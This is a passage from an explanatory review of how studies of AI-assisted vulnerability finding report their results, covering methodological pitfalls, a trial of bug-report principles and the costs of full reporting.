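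Every paper reviewed had at least one pitfall. The papers discussed only 15.7% of the pitfalls that the reviewers rated as present, partly present or likely present. The most common was failing to identify the model version, which was fully present in 53 papers and discussed in none. The model version can have a large effect on results. In a test on hate speech, one version of GPT-4 caught 82% of the hateful posts and another caught 41%.

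The review may overstate how often data leakage affected results. The reviewers found definite, partial or likely leakage in 47 papers, but 27 were only "likely", usually because the test data had been online before the model's training ended. Evertz and colleagues then tested seven models on PrimeVul, a well-known collection of real vulnerabilities. No model could complete any of 100 descriptions of code changes or 100 functions, so the test gave no evidence that the models had memorized the data.

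A paper could avoid all nine pitfalls and still make a misleading comparison. The list covers leakage, model judges and fixed prompts, but not duplicate findings, human selection of results, unequal budgets or numbers of attempts, stopping after a success, or comparisons on different targets. It also doesn't cover the scaffold's contribution, apart from the prompt. Only 15 of the 72 papers studied vulnerability detection, and the review did not include announcements by laboratories and vendors, where many claims about live software appear.

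### A trial of three reporting principles

Better evidence in each report might also help the people who receive it. Liu and colleagues recommend that reporters give enough detail to reproduce the bug, test the AI's claims before submitting them, and disclose the use of AI while keeping a person responsible for follow-up. They then followed these three principles for 53 reports of their own, published in their November 2026 study.

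Maintainers accepted 37 of the reports (69.81%), rejected two and had not decided on the other 14. If no verdict changes, the final acceptance rate will be between 70% and 96%. Maintainers had confirmed only 25.51% of the large set of reports that Liu and colleagues studied.

The comparison doesn't show that the principles caused the difference. The 53 bugs all came from fuzzing, which normally provides an input that triggers the fault, while many of the other reports had no such evidence. An internal team had also screened the 53 reports, and there was no control group. Maintainers were also judging whether each report described a bug, not whether it described a vulnerability. A fairer test would start with bugs that reviewers had already checked, randomly choose which ones to report with the full template, and compare the maintainers' verdicts and the hours they spent.

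### Is full reporting too expensive?

In the invented study, the 640 runs on known flaws cost at most $9,600, and the 20 open-ended campaigns cost $4,000. Two reviewers must also each judge up to 118 candidates. Pesoli and colleagues assume that a review takes half an hour to two hours per candidate and costs $100 to $250 an hour, so reviewing all 118 would take 118 to 472 hours in total and cost $11,800 to $118,000.

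Checking is therefore likely to be the largest expense, but most of it isn't due to reporting, because a team has to check its findings anyway before it can claim that they are real. Most of the essential fields are then already in its logs and bills, and adding them to the report might take a few hours. A team that can't afford to check everything can review a random sample or have the second reviewer judge only some of the candidates.

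The objection is stronger for maintainers' hours. Volunteers shouldn't have to time their work for someone else's benchmark, and a rough estimate from a few willing projects is better than requiring every project to keep records. Strict requirements could also leave comparisons to large companies, which have the most to gain from the results. But small teams can report thoroughly. Neef and colleagues used subscriptions costing about €20 a month for the commercial models. They ran one of the other three models on their own machine and two on computers provided by the Fraunhofer Institute. Their 360 analyses took 32 hours of running time, and they published all their code and data.

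The amount of reporting should also depend on the claim. A researcher who has found one serious flaw needs to prove only that the flaw is real, and can leave most of the fields blank. A company that says its system finds more vulnerabilities than a competitor's needs to run a matched comparison or make a smaller claim.
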